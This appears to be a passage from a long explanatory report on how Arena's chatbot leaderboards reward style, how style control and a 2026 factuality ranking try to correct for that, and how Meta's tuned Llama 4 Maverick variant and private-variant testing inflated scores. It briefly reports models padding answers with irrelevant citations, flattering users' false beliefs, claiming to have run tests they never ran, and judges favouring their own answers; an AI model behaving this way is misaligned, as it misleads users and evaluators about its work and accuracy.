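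The coefficient for the number of citations may include some of the effect of length, because longer answers have room for more links and Miroyan and colleagues appear to have estimated the two separately. In the August 2024 data, the effect of lists shrank by almost three quarters once the fit included length. The effect of citations might shrink less, but 36 points is probably too high. The citation effect was largest for requests for analysis, such as weighing the pros and cons of nuclear power, and was not significant for practical guidance.

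Miroyan and colleagues tested whether voters cared about the content of the cited pages. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight prompt categories and downloaded the cited pages, including YouTube transcripts where available. After they dropped conversations whose pages they could not retrieve, 780 conversations and more than 20,000 pages remained.

A Gemini model then split each answer into claims and matched each claim to the page cited for it. Based on the page's content, it labeled each citation as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The researchers counted the three kinds of citation in each answer and added the counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

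Voters favored answers with irrelevant citations nearly as much as answers with supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that voters do not distinguish between the two and may be swayed by the presence of links alone. That is plausible, since voters would have to open and read each cited page to notice the difference. If adding links does win votes, a developer could raise a model's score by adding irrelevant citations.

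The evidence for this is weaker than the two similar coefficients make it look. Human experts checked some of the Gemini model's labels, but the paper gives no accuracy figure. The "irrelevant" label also covers both citations that had nothing to do with the claim and citations where the answer inferred slightly more than the page supported. In the second case, voters may have liked a claim that was true and useful but poorly sourced. Long answers also contain more citations of every kind, so length could be raising both coefficients.

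The result for contradicting citations is even less informative, and it does not show that contradictions are harmless to a model's score. Voters may not notice contradictions, or such citations may be too rare in 780 conversations for a clear estimate.

Miroyan and colleagues also sorted the cited websites by type and estimated each type's effect, holding the total number of citations constant. Citing technical sites such as Stack Overflow was associated with a gain of about 13 points (0.073). Citing community sites and blogs (0.061) or social media (0.057) was also associated with a gain. Citing Wikipedia was associated with a loss of about 12 points (−0.071).

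Voters probably don't dislike Wikipedia as such. When the researchers read rejected answers that cited it, they found that the articles were often too long and broad for the question, or not recent enough. In one battle about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winner cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had newer information, so the voter may have preferred the more current answer. The categories are also crude. The Wikipedia group includes wikiHow, and any web address containing "blog" counts as a community site.

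When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, number of citations and type of source all at once, the models' scores moved closer together, especially those of Perplexity's top three models. Much of the difference between models from the same family may therefore come from how much they write and what they cite. But the researchers add that answers with more citations may also be more accurate or more thorough, in which case the adjustment removes some real differences in quality.

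### When length is part of the merit

LMSYS raised the same problem in its original post. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step will give a longer answer, and often a better one. The votes show that longer answers win more often, but they don't show whether voters liked the length itself or the extra content.

In the example of V and T, style control took 42 points from V. A reader interested in quality would want that if V had padded its answers. But suppose V used the extra 400 tokens to check its work and correct mistakes, and voters cared only about correctness. The votes could be the same, and style control would take the same 42 points, even though V had gained all of them by giving more correct answers.

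Scale AI had a similar problem with loading time. Its voters preferred answers that took longer to arrive, and the company suggests they may associate a wait with careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which works through a problem before answering, from 2nd to 7th. But in battles between thinking and ordinary versions of the Claude models, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts. Some slower answers were better because the model had spent longer on them, so the adjustment removed part of the benefit of reasoning.

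Adjusting for formatting was easier to justify for OpenAI's o3. The developer version often returned answers without the marks that produce headings and lists, and Scale AI showed them unchanged. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from 9th to 5th. Missing formatting marks reveal little about how well a model reasons, so removing their effect is sensible. The statistical method is the same for o3 and the thinking models, but deciding which adjustment is fair requires knowing why the answers differ, which the votes don't show.

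Style control also leaves most of the advantage of web search in place. If one model gives the result of last night's game in a single line and another says in a single line that it can't answer, the two responses have almost the same length and formatting, so a win for the first model still raises its adjusted score. When search makes answers longer, style control removes some of its effect, but the part removed may reflect useful information as well as padding.

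### Tone and flattery

Features that nobody measures still affect the scores. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (LMArena, 2025) addressed one such feature, emotional tone, after LMArena noticed that newer models sounded more emotional than older ones. LMArena counted the emojis in each answer and had a Gemini model label the tone of each chatbot's side of the conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. It then added both measures to the features that style control already used.

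Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. When Arena left out formatting and kept only tone and emojis, a positive tone still had a strong effect.

Arena also published win rates by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, about what a 100-point lead would produce. These figures exaggerate the effect of tone if the newer, more emotional models were also better. The regression is more reliable here because it accounts for each model's strength when estimating the effect of tone.

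The best tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted. A single tone coefficient averages over such cases, just as the length coefficient averages over lookups and essays.

Flattery is harder to measure than enthusiasm. Arena instructed the Gemini model to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's style, so a cheerful explanation of photosynthesis would count as positive, while an answer that calmly agreed with a user's false belief would count as neutral. Adjusting for tone would therefore take points from the cheerful explanation but not from the misleading answer. To detect flattery, the labelling model would have to take into account what the user believed or wanted to hear, and judge whether the agreement or praise was deserved.

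Arena said it would soon add tone to every category of the leaderboard, but it is unclear whether it did. The 2026 help page on factuality names tone, length and formatting as things that can lead voters to choose an inaccurate answer, but it does not list the features style control currently includes.

### Changing the style at random

Arena could measure the effect of style more reliably by changing it on purpose, for example by removing the headings, bold type and lists from randomly chosen answers before showing them. The words would stay the same, so a difference in win rates between the formatted and plain versions would have to come from formatting. Length is harder to test because cutting an answer usually removes content. A language model could write a shorter version, but somebody would have to check that it kept everything important.

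LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. The research posts that Arena (2026) lists from November 2025 to November 2026 include no such trial. Arena has instead moved towards directly checking the claims in answers. In July 2026 it argued that rewarding good style was fine, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job, and that the real worry was that style could hide errors.

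Search Arena did randomise one aspect of presentation in 2025, the citation format. Each company formats its citations differently, which could influence voters or reveal which model wrote an answer, so Miroyan and colleagues randomly showed answers in either the company's own format or a standard one. The format had no significant effect on votes or rankings. Voters are therefore unlikely to favour answers with citations because of how the links look. The experiment did not vary the number of links, so it remains unclear whether adding more of them wins votes.

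## Arena's factuality ranking of 2026: checking claims beside votes

Style control uses the votes to estimate how much presentation helped a model. On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines the votes with automated checks of the claims in each answer, to look directly for factual errors that good presentation might hide.

Votes reflect accuracy, but mainly when an answer is badly wrong. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 115,396 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025 in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They had a language model score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, and controlled for length, formatting, tone and the model that wrote the answer. If two answers are otherwise alike, a typical voter picks one scored 7 over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but picks one scored 10 over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. That is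 a smaller effect than making an answer one standard deviation longer, which gives it a 60% win rate.

### From an answer to an accuracy label

Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits the answers into single claims. This way of splitting answers comes from earlier research on long answers. *ElementCheck* (2026) credits FActScore, a 2023 method, with being the first to check long texts claim by claim, and *EAVer* (2026) describes SAFE, a method that added web searches.

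Arena keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. It would keep a statement about a programming function's default setting, but not the opinion that a president is doing a good job or a detail in an invented story. Search agents, which are language models that search the web, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims of known accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely should be true.

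If p̄_A and p̄_B are the average probabilities for the claims in answers A and B, the accuracy label for the battle is

1 / (1 + e^(−(p̄_A − p̄_B)/T))

A label of 1 is a clear win for A, and 0.5 is a tie. The constant T sets how far a given gap between the two averages moves the label from 0.5. For example, if T were 0.04, averages of 0.92 for A and 0.82 for B would give a label of 0.92, while averages of 0.92 and 0.90 would give 0.62.

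Arena chooses T so that the labels vary as much as the human votes do. As a result, an ordinary difference in accuracy between two answers counts almost as much as a clear win. For example, if a quarter of votes are ties and the rest are clear wins, the root-mean-square distance of the votes from one half is about 0.43. Labels with the same spread must typically lie near 0.07 or 0.93.

If only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle counts as a tie when those claims are true overall, and that answer loses when they are false overall. If neither answer makes any, only the vote counts. A model that refuses to answer can therefore never lose on accuracy, so Arena relies on voters to penalize refusals.

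Averaging also creates a new way to game the ranking. An answer with one false claim in five is about 80% accurate. If the model adds five obvious truths, the figure rises to about 90% even though the false claim remains.

### What a weight of 25% does

Arena fits one set of strengths to the votes and the accuracy labels together, in what it calls a composite Bradley-Terry model. It looks for the strengths that minimise

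(1 − w)·L_votes + w·L_accuracy

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Each L measures how badly the strengths predict one kind of result, presumably as an average per battle, since the votes far outnumber the labels. The weight w is 0.25 by default.

If two models meet only each other and the penalty is left out, a model's fitted win probability is the weighted average of its vote win rate and its average accuracy label. Suppose model A wins 55% of the votes but averages only 0.40 on the accuracy labels. With a weight of 0.25 on accuracy, its combined win rate is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40% = 51.25%, so its lead shrinks from 35 rating points to 9. If accuracy had a weight of one third, the models would tie, and at any higher weight A would fall behind.

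Arena says it chose 25% to keep inaccurate models off the top of the table while still respecting what people prefer. The arithmetic supports the first aim. A model that wins 55% of the votes but averages only 0.20 on accuracy would fall from 35 points ahead to 26 behind, which is a large drop in such a close table.

The data don't support a weight of 25% over 15% or 40%. The right weight depends on how much a false claim could harm the reader, which differs between a film recommendation and a drug dose. A larger T would also weaken the accuracy part even at the same weight, because it would pull every label towards 0.5. Readers cannot change the weight on the leaderboard, although Arena says its method would allow it.

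### What two million claims showed

The launch data covered over two million claims.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Share of claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

Claims in Search Arena were slightly more accurate than those in Text Arena, but its answers contained nearly twice as many. The average answer therefore contained about one false claim in Search Arena and about 0.65 in Text Arena.

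The two arenas receive different prompts, so the two-point difference in accuracy does not measure the effect of search. Arena confirms that its automatic routing sends Search Arena the prompts likely to need web access. This removes many questions that the models in Text Arena would get wrong, so the gap probably understates how much search helps on the same prompt.

Arena also plotted how each model's score changes as the weight on accuracy rises from 0 to 100%. Most of the models that voters like best lose points. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fall heavily. Newer models are not always more accurate. The Gemini 2.5 series from 2025 was still Google's most accurate, and Grok 4.1 did much worse than Grok 4.

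The pattern was similar in Search Arena, where every model can search. This is modest evidence that undisclosed web access by some models does not explain the differences between companies in Text Arena. It is only modest because a company whose models are accurate from memory may also have built a better search tool.

Across models, vote-based and accuracy-based scores had only a weak positive correlation. That correlation uses each model's average scores, and Arena does not report how often voters chose the less accurate answer in individual battles. Estimates by Fradkin and colleagues suggest that voters often do this when the errors are small.

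Fradkin and colleagues also found that differences between models explain only 9% of the variation in accuracy. The rest is variation between answers by the same model, so it would take nearly 800 answers to estimate a model's average accuracy to within 0.2 points on their ten-point scale. Arena's margins of error tend to widen as the weight on accuracy increases, because Arena has fewer checked battles than votes.

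### More accurate without reasoning better

The factuality ranking can expose answers that only look well researched. Irrelevant citations appear to win votes on Search Arena, but they don't make an answer more accurate, so a model that relies on them would lose points once accuracy counts.

The ranking cannot show whether a model got a fact right by reasoning, from memory or by looking it up. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 23% of the open questions correctly without search and about 92% with it.

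Those questions were an extreme case because the researchers chose facts the models could not have learned in training. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot users. They let four models decide when to search, then turned search off and reran the prompts that had led to a search. An automated judge scored the answers' factuality out of 5.

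| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Factuality on those prompts, search off | Search on | Average over all prompts, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 | 3.56 | 3.95 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 3.43 |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores Amani and colleagues report, assuming that turning search off changes nothing on prompts where the model did not use it. Grok and Claude score almost the same without search, but Grok scores nearly half a point higher with it. An accuracy ranking of these models would therefore depend partly on whether they could search and how well they used the results. The scores are rough, since the judge came within one point of human raters only 67% to 77% of the time.

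If a model with search entered Text Arena today, the factuality setting could increase its advantage. In the earlier example of two models that reason equally well, the one with search won 53% of the votes, a lead of 21 points. If it also averages 0.60 on the accuracy labels, its combined win rate is 54.75% and its lead grows to 33 points.

Arena's rule for answers without claims limits this effect. If one model looks up last night's score and the other says it cannot, the first will probably win the vote, but the accuracy label is a tie. The model with search gains on accuracy only if its opponent guesses wrong, so its advantage depends on how often the other models guess.

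Even in Search Arena, accuracy depends partly on the search engine and on how many pages a model reads. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests search skill separately, using questions that cover obscure subjects or take several steps to look up. Arena's combined score has no separate figure for search skill. Comparing models' reasoning would require a test in which search could not help.

### Where the checker can go wrong

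An automated fact-checker can fail to find the right evidence, or find it and misjudge it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on 293 claims to distinguish these errors. Given a small collection containing the right evidence, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, and in 33 of those cases the model had received all the evidence. When the system had to search the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Arena's checkers may be much better than this model, but the launch post doesn't include an error rate for them.

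Outdated information can lead a checker to accept false claims and reject true ones. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to check whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. A checker that made this mistake would mark down a model that had correctly named Lores.

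Adjusting the probabilities does not solve this problem, because they can be right on average and still overrate one model and underrate another. Random mistakes would mostly make the models look more alike, but mistakes that favour a particular kind of answer would change the ranking. Models with search may benefit from such mistakes, because a checker that finds the same mistaken web page as the model will mark the false claim as correct.

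The checkers might also favour models from their own family. In September 2026 Arena reported that language-model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Checking a single claim against sources leaves less room for such a preference than choosing between whole answers. Still, Arena has not named the checkers, and readers would need to know whether they include GPT or Grok models before trusting the finding that those two families gain.

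The result also depends on how Arena splits the text into claims. The sentence "Paris, the capital of France, has ten million residents within its city limits" is false as a single claim, but if it is split into two claims, one is true and the other false.

Accuracy may also be harder to judge in some subjects than in others. Arena found that models were least accurate on legal and government tasks. The models may make more mistakes on these tasks, or the checkers may be worse at judging them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that search made GPT models much better at checking political claims, but Gemini models with search did worse than their standard versions.

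The checks miss many failures of reasoning. A model can draw the wrong conclusion from true facts, and if that conclusion is a recommendation or a judgement, web sources cannot show whether it is right. Arena also points out that its checks do not cover false statements about the conversation itself, such as a model's claim to have run tests that it never ran. It calls the checking "very pedantic", so a trivial error in a useful answer can lower a model's score.

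### Votes remain the default

Readers see the factuality ranking only if they select it in the leaderboard's filters. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no change to this up to 26 October 2026. News reports still quote the default scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from a Chinese technology news site, listed Claude Fable 5 first in September with 1,507 points and noted that the ranking reflected users' subjective preferences. As long as companies and journalists cite the default scores, a developer has little reason to give up votes for accuracy.

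On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval scores, which also use software to judge answers but predict votes instead of checking claims. Arena trained a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, on millions of past votes. To rate a new model, Arena has it answer real prompts from the site, uses the reward model in place of voters to compare those answers with other models' answers, and combines the results with human votes on the other models. This gives a provisional score in under an hour. In a test on models released after April 2026, the rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with those from human votes.

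That result shows that AutoEval predicts voters' choices well, including those based on style. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a language model instructed to prefer longer answers reproduced 57.1% of the Arena votes in one study, so length is an easy cue for a reward model to learn. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four other reward models on questions from Arena and found that they favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. The high correlation suggests that Arena's own reward model does not exaggerate voters' tastes enough to change many ranks. However, a developer who tunes a model to those tastes can expect a high AutoEval score on the day of release, whether or not the model's claims are true.

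## Llama 4 Maverick: a version tuned for voters

The best-documented case of a developer tuning a model to voters' tastes is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download and run it. In the announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena".

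That score put the experimental version second on Text Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had not released that version, and its announcement combined the experimental version's score with the released model's cost.

### One week in April

Testers soon found that the version of Maverick they could run did not perform like the one on Arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the differences remained even when people used the system prompt Meta recommended. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that had not yet set the model up properly. He also denied that Meta had trained on test questions.

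On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and promised to add the released weights to the leaderboard and update its policy. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had optimised this one for chat.

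By 11 April the released version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that Arena would score only the unmodified version from then on. The experimental version is missing from the top of the table Willison copied on 17 April, where a version of GPT-4o is second with 1,407 points.

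The Decoder warned that the score differences between models were often marginal, so a drop of thirty places may mean less than it seems to. Ranking 32nd also doesn't show that the released Maverick reasoned badly. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines seven standard tests into one index, gave it 49 points, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Willison, Sonnet was 20th on Arena a few weeks later. The released Maverick did much worse on long texts, scoring 28.1% on a reading comprehension test with stories of 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

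### What the tuned version's answers looked like

The Decoder found that the experimental version's answers in the published battles were consistently longer than its opponents', with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In an extreme example from Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, the tuned Maverick was asked what time it was and produced several bulleted options with bold text and emojis, without answering the question.

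Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about what tossing a coin would give. Academic researchers found much higher agreement, 68% to 83%, when experts rejudged Arena battles. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the view that casual voters give poor feedback, so the academic figures deserve more weight.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a better idea of which habits win votes, with coefficients for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting. The points below use the same conversion as before.

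| Feature | Coefficient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | 41 |
| Headers | 0.029 | 5 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 5 |
| Lists | 0.020 | 3 |
| Bold | 0.014 | 2 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −1 |

Length again had by far the largest effect. Emojis, the habit people mocked most in Maverick, brought no gain. But cheerful answers presumably contain most of the emojis, so the tone coefficients may include some of their effect. The coefficients also average over all models, and the published analysis does not break down Maverick's own gain by feature.

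LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 battles from 17 April to 25 July, and Liu (2026) used them to test how well style alone predicts the winner. Liu measured eleven features, including word count, paragraphs and a score for flattery. Given one winning and one losing answer at random, a predictor based on these features scored the winner higher 65.6% of the time. When the two competitors were about equally strong, this fell to 58.5%, and word count mattered much less, while paragraphs and lists mattered more. A model near the top of the leaderboard often faces models of similar strength, so formatting may have helped Maverick more than Arena's coefficients suggest.

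Flattery had no significant effect in Liu's analysis (p = 0.72), but the analysis used a simple text score, which measures flattery poorly, so this is weak evidence that flattery doesn't work. The battles also took place after the experimental version had left the top of the leaderboard, so they show what voters reward but not how Meta's version won its votes.

### Why style control did not expose the swap

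With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, and its score dropped 110 points to 1,307. Arena scores have no natural zero, so Arena fixes an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and scores the rest relative to it. If style control changes Mixtral's estimated strength, every other score shifts too, so the 110-point drop doesn't measure how much style had helped the experimental version.

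A drop of three places would not have alerted anyone. In the table of 17 April, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both fell from joint second to fourth under style control, and nobody accused their developers of entering a different model. But Maverick fell thirty places when the released version replaced the experimental one.

The two drops are not directly comparable. The released version probably gave plainer answers, so style control may have raised it above 32nd and narrowed the gap between the two versions. Tone may explain some of the remaining gap, since the experimental version dropped when Arena adjusted for tone. The tuning may also have made some answers more helpful. Measuring how much of the gap came from style would require style-controlled scores for both versions from the same fit.

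### Disclosure and taste

People raised two separate objections, one to the secrecy and one to the style of the answers. If Meta had released the experimental version, everyone could have used the model that ranked second, and critics could only have complained about its long, chatty answers. An unreleased version that was terse and excellent at mathematics would have drawn no complaints about style, but its ranking would still have misled people who downloaded Maverick.

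The model's name on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", gave some warning that it was not the public release, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* observed that many users still assumed it was the public release. Readers could take "experimental" to mean an early version of the same model, since the word does not indicate that Meta had tuned this version for voters and was releasing a different one.

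Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later confirmed the tuning in a podcast interview that Willison quoted on 1 May. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He was arguing that Arena is easy to game, which suited Meta because its released model ranked 32nd, but his account of what his own team did is still good evidence. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

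Arena objected to the poor disclosure but defends tuning to preferences in general. Later that spring, researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities criticised Arena for letting a few large companies test many versions privately (27 in Meta's case). In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Arena answered that subjective preferences matter because people are the ones who use the models. It said it is "a positive thing" if testing on Arena helps developers meet the preferences of millions of people.

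Arena has since tuned models to its own votes. In October 2026 it described training the image model FLUX.2-dev on five million votes, combined with explicit quality criteria, which raised the model to second place in the text-to-image ranking. Arena's argument is strongest for pictures, where pleasing the viewer is much of the purpose, and weaker for answers to factual questions, where voters often miss errors.

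404 Media's reporter worried that the leaderboard rewards developers for designing models that score well instead of models that are more useful or safer. The blogger Sean Goedecke suggested that users may "genuinely prefer slop". But a person who enjoys one exuberant answer may tire of the style after a week, and a vote on a single short conversation cannot reflect that.

Researchers could use the published battles to test whether the tuning made answers less accurate. They could check the claims in the tuned version's answers with the method Arena now uses for its factuality ranking, then compare the results with those for the released version's answers to the same prompts.

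### How to compare a tested version with the released one

Evaluators can detect such a swap by ranking the released version on fresh votes and comparing its answers with those of the version that earned the score, both of which were part of Arena's response in April 2025.

Arena now publishes a score after at least 1,000 votes, though it typically collects more. That minimum may be too small to compare the two versions. With 1,000 decisive votes per version, each score has a margin of error of about 22 points, and the difference between them has a margin of about 30. A test of that size could miss an advantage nearly as large as the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. With 3,000 votes each, the margin on the difference shrinks to about 18 points. Pairing the two versions directly is more efficient, since 1,000 decisive battles between them would give a margin of about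 22 points on the difference.

The votes should also come from the same period. In May 2025, LMArena introduced a new website where visitors could continue a conversation after voting, and the site passed the winning answer to the next pair of models. LMArena found that counting these later votes notably raised the released Maverick's score and lowered the scores of all the Gemini models. If a developer had tested one version on the old site and released another after the change, the new site alone could have made their scores differ.

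Comparing answers takes less data, because their length and format can be measured without any votes. A few dozen prompts sent to both versions should be enough to show that one writes twice as much as the other. The battles Arena published in April 2025 could not show this by themselves, because they matched the experimental version against other companies' models. But Meta had released Maverick's weights, so anyone could run the same prompts through the public version. With a closed model, outsiders would have to use the developer's paid service and trust that it had not changed since the release.

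If the answers differ, the cause may be something other than tuning. Al-Dahle's explanation was reasonable in principle, because the same weights can give different results on different hosts. To account for this, Arena says it listed the image model Seedream 4 separately for each host in September 2025. It also says that in August 2026 it replaced scores for Nvidia's Cosmos3 image models running on an outside host with scores from the models' native service. A fair comparison would therefore give both versions the same host, system prompt and settings.

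### The rule that the two must be identical

The policy that LMArena (2025) published on 27 May, seven weeks after the Maverick affair, did not require the tested and released versions of a model to be identical. It provided for marking a score "provisional" only if more than ten models had been in testing at the same time. In September 2025 Arena began marking the score of any model it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived after the release. Its present rule, which requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, appears in the policy dated 30 April 2026.

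This requirement applies when a developer wants a published score before the model is available elsewhere. The developer must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and let visitors chat with it on Arena until then. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the entry until it can evaluate the model again.

Under this rule, Meta could have entered the experimental Maverick for an early score only by releasing it or by making a false statement. The penalty is mild, however, because a developer caught breaking the rule loses the score after already using it to publicize the launch. The experimental Maverick held its rank only for the few days when most people were reading about Llama 4.

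The policy does not explain how Arena would discover a difference. It states no schedule for testing released models against their earlier versions and no limit on how much two sets of answers may differ. Developers only have to keep the model available to Arena for 30 days. After that, a gradual change to the public version could go unnoticed unless Arena or its users happened to compare the two versions.

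The "preliminary" mark covers more models, but its effectiveness depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes, which the policy does not make clear. Suppose a tuned version earned 3,000 votes with a 60-point advantage over the version later released. If Arena kept those votes and added 1,000 for the released version, the combined score would still be about 45 points too high. Discarding the old votes would remove the error.

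No rule requiring the ranked and released models to be identical can prevent tuning to voters' taste, because a developer that releases the tuned model complies fully. The policy also leaves unclear whether a model still counts as identical if its weights stay the same but the developer changes its system prompt, tools or the amount of reasoning it does before answering.

### Later cases

No later case on record closely resembles Maverick's. As of 26 October 2026, no entry in Arena's changelog attributes a model's removal to a difference between its tested and released versions, although Arena keeps its main list of retired models elsewhere.

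Several entries instead concern names that could mislead. On 5 December 2025, Arena renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat", one day after it added a separate reasoning version. In the eleven weeks before the change, readers could have mistaken the chat version's score for the reasoning version's. In April 2026, Arena added "preview" to the name of Trinity Large, which had been on the table since February. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it also listed five dated versions of "amazon-nova-experimental-chat". The dates distinguish these versions, but readers still have to find out which, if any, Amazon released under another name.

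Arena handled Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus more cleanly. In June 2026 it removed the preview from its image understanding ranking and added the released model as a new entry, so the preview's score did not carry over to the released model.

A product can change while keeping its name, as Claude Fable 5 did. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 and later re-released it with a new classifier. This program flags prompts as possible cybersecurity risks and sends the blocked ones to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that the new release solved 54.8% of the tasks in a software engineering test, about 10 percentage points less than in June, but performed much the same on professional services tasks.

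Testers differed on whether to count Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted them, while Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. A score that includes them measures the product a customer gets, while one that treats refusals as failures comes closer to measuring what Fable 5 itself will do.

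On 12 July Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores for coding, documents, image understanding and search, using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason, but the re-release is the obvious explanation. The changelog entry does not mention Text Arena. If Arena kept the June votes there, the score of 1,507 that put Fable 5 first in September combined votes on two versions of the product.

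## Private variants: testing many and publishing the best

The experimental Maverick was one of many unreleased models that Meta appears to have tested on Arena in early 2025. A developer can enter several versions of an upcoming model under codenames, called private variants, wait for the votes, and publish only the version with the highest score. This strategy is best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions tested. It can raise a score because the winning version got lucky votes, because voters prefer its answers, or both.

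*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of the practice. It covers January 2024 to April 2025 and uses records of about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers.

### A study by competitors

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose Command and Aya models compete on Arena. Another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models there. The paper discloses Cohere's stake. In late 2024, the Cohere researchers noticed that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals, and they asked Arena why. In those discussions, they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants at once.

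Most of the 2 million battles come from Arena's own data releases, which leave out battles with unreleased models, so Singh and colleagues had to collect their own data to find private variants. From January to March 2025, their script opened about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total, and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. Arena's filters drop such conversations, but as a further precaution the script also asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. About 500 more battles in March covered Arena's ranking for image understanding.

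| Developer | Private variants on the main arena | Further variants on the image understanding arena |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

Cohere's four variants on the main arena were part of the researchers' own experiments. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories, and the makers of the models behind 14 other codenames, such as "kiwi" and "pegasus", were never revealed.

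These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' replies about who made them. Replies from one Meta variant, "kronus", named its maker 73 times, but those from the seven "unicorn-engine" variants did so only 18 times in total. Such replies can also be wrong. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt on to another model, identified themselves as ChatGPT. Other companies can build on Meta's Llama models because the weights are public, so a variant that identified itself as Llama may not have come from Meta. The counts may also be too low, because a sample of 150 battles a day will miss some variants that were online only briefly. Arena disputed several of the paper's claims in its published reply, but not the figure of 27.

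The number of private variants may be larger than the N in best-of-N, because the variants may be versions of different models. Singh and colleagues link Google's ten variants to the release of Gemma 3, a model with public weights, but only one of the ten was identified as Gemma in its responses. The other nine were identified only as trained by Google, so they may have been versions of other models. Meta's 27 may likewise have included versions of more than one Llama 4 model.

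*The Leaderboard Illusion* says in its conference abstract that one provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place. That model is evidently the experimental Maverick, although Meta published only its score. One would expect this sequence if Meta had picked the best of 27, but the other 26 scores have never been made public, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can check.

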